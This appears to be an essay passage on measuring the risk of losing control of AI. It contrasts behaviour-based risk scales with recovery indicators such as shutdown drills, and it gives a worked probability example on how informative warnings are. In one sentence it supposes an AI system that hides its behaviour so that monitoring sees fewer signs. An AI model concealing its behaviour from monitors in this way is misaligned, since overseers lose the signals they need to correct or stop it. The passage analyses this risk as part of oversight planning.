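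A shared scale is useful because it makes people decide in advance what would worry them. But below level 5, it measures how AI systems behave, not whether people could still correct them. Two countries could both be at level 3, one with practised shutdown procedures and staff who can work without AI, and the other with neither. Indicators of recovery would fill this gap, such as how many minutes the last shutdown drill took or what share of hospitals ran for a day without AI in the past year. A system that hides its behaviour well also produces fewer indications, and better monitoring produces more even if the systems have not changed.

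Nobody can measure how reliably warnings precede an event that has never happened. Suppose there is a 2% chance of losing control of AI in the next five years, and that warnings would appear in 90% of the cases where control is lost and 30% of the cases where it is not. Seeing warnings would raise the chance to about 6%, and seeing none would lower it to 0.3%. If warnings would appear in only 50% of the cases where control is lost, seeing none would lower the chance only to 1.4%, nearly five times as high. Experience with ordinary systems can help analysts estimate the 30% figure, but they have no past cases from which to learn whether the other figure is 90% or 50%.
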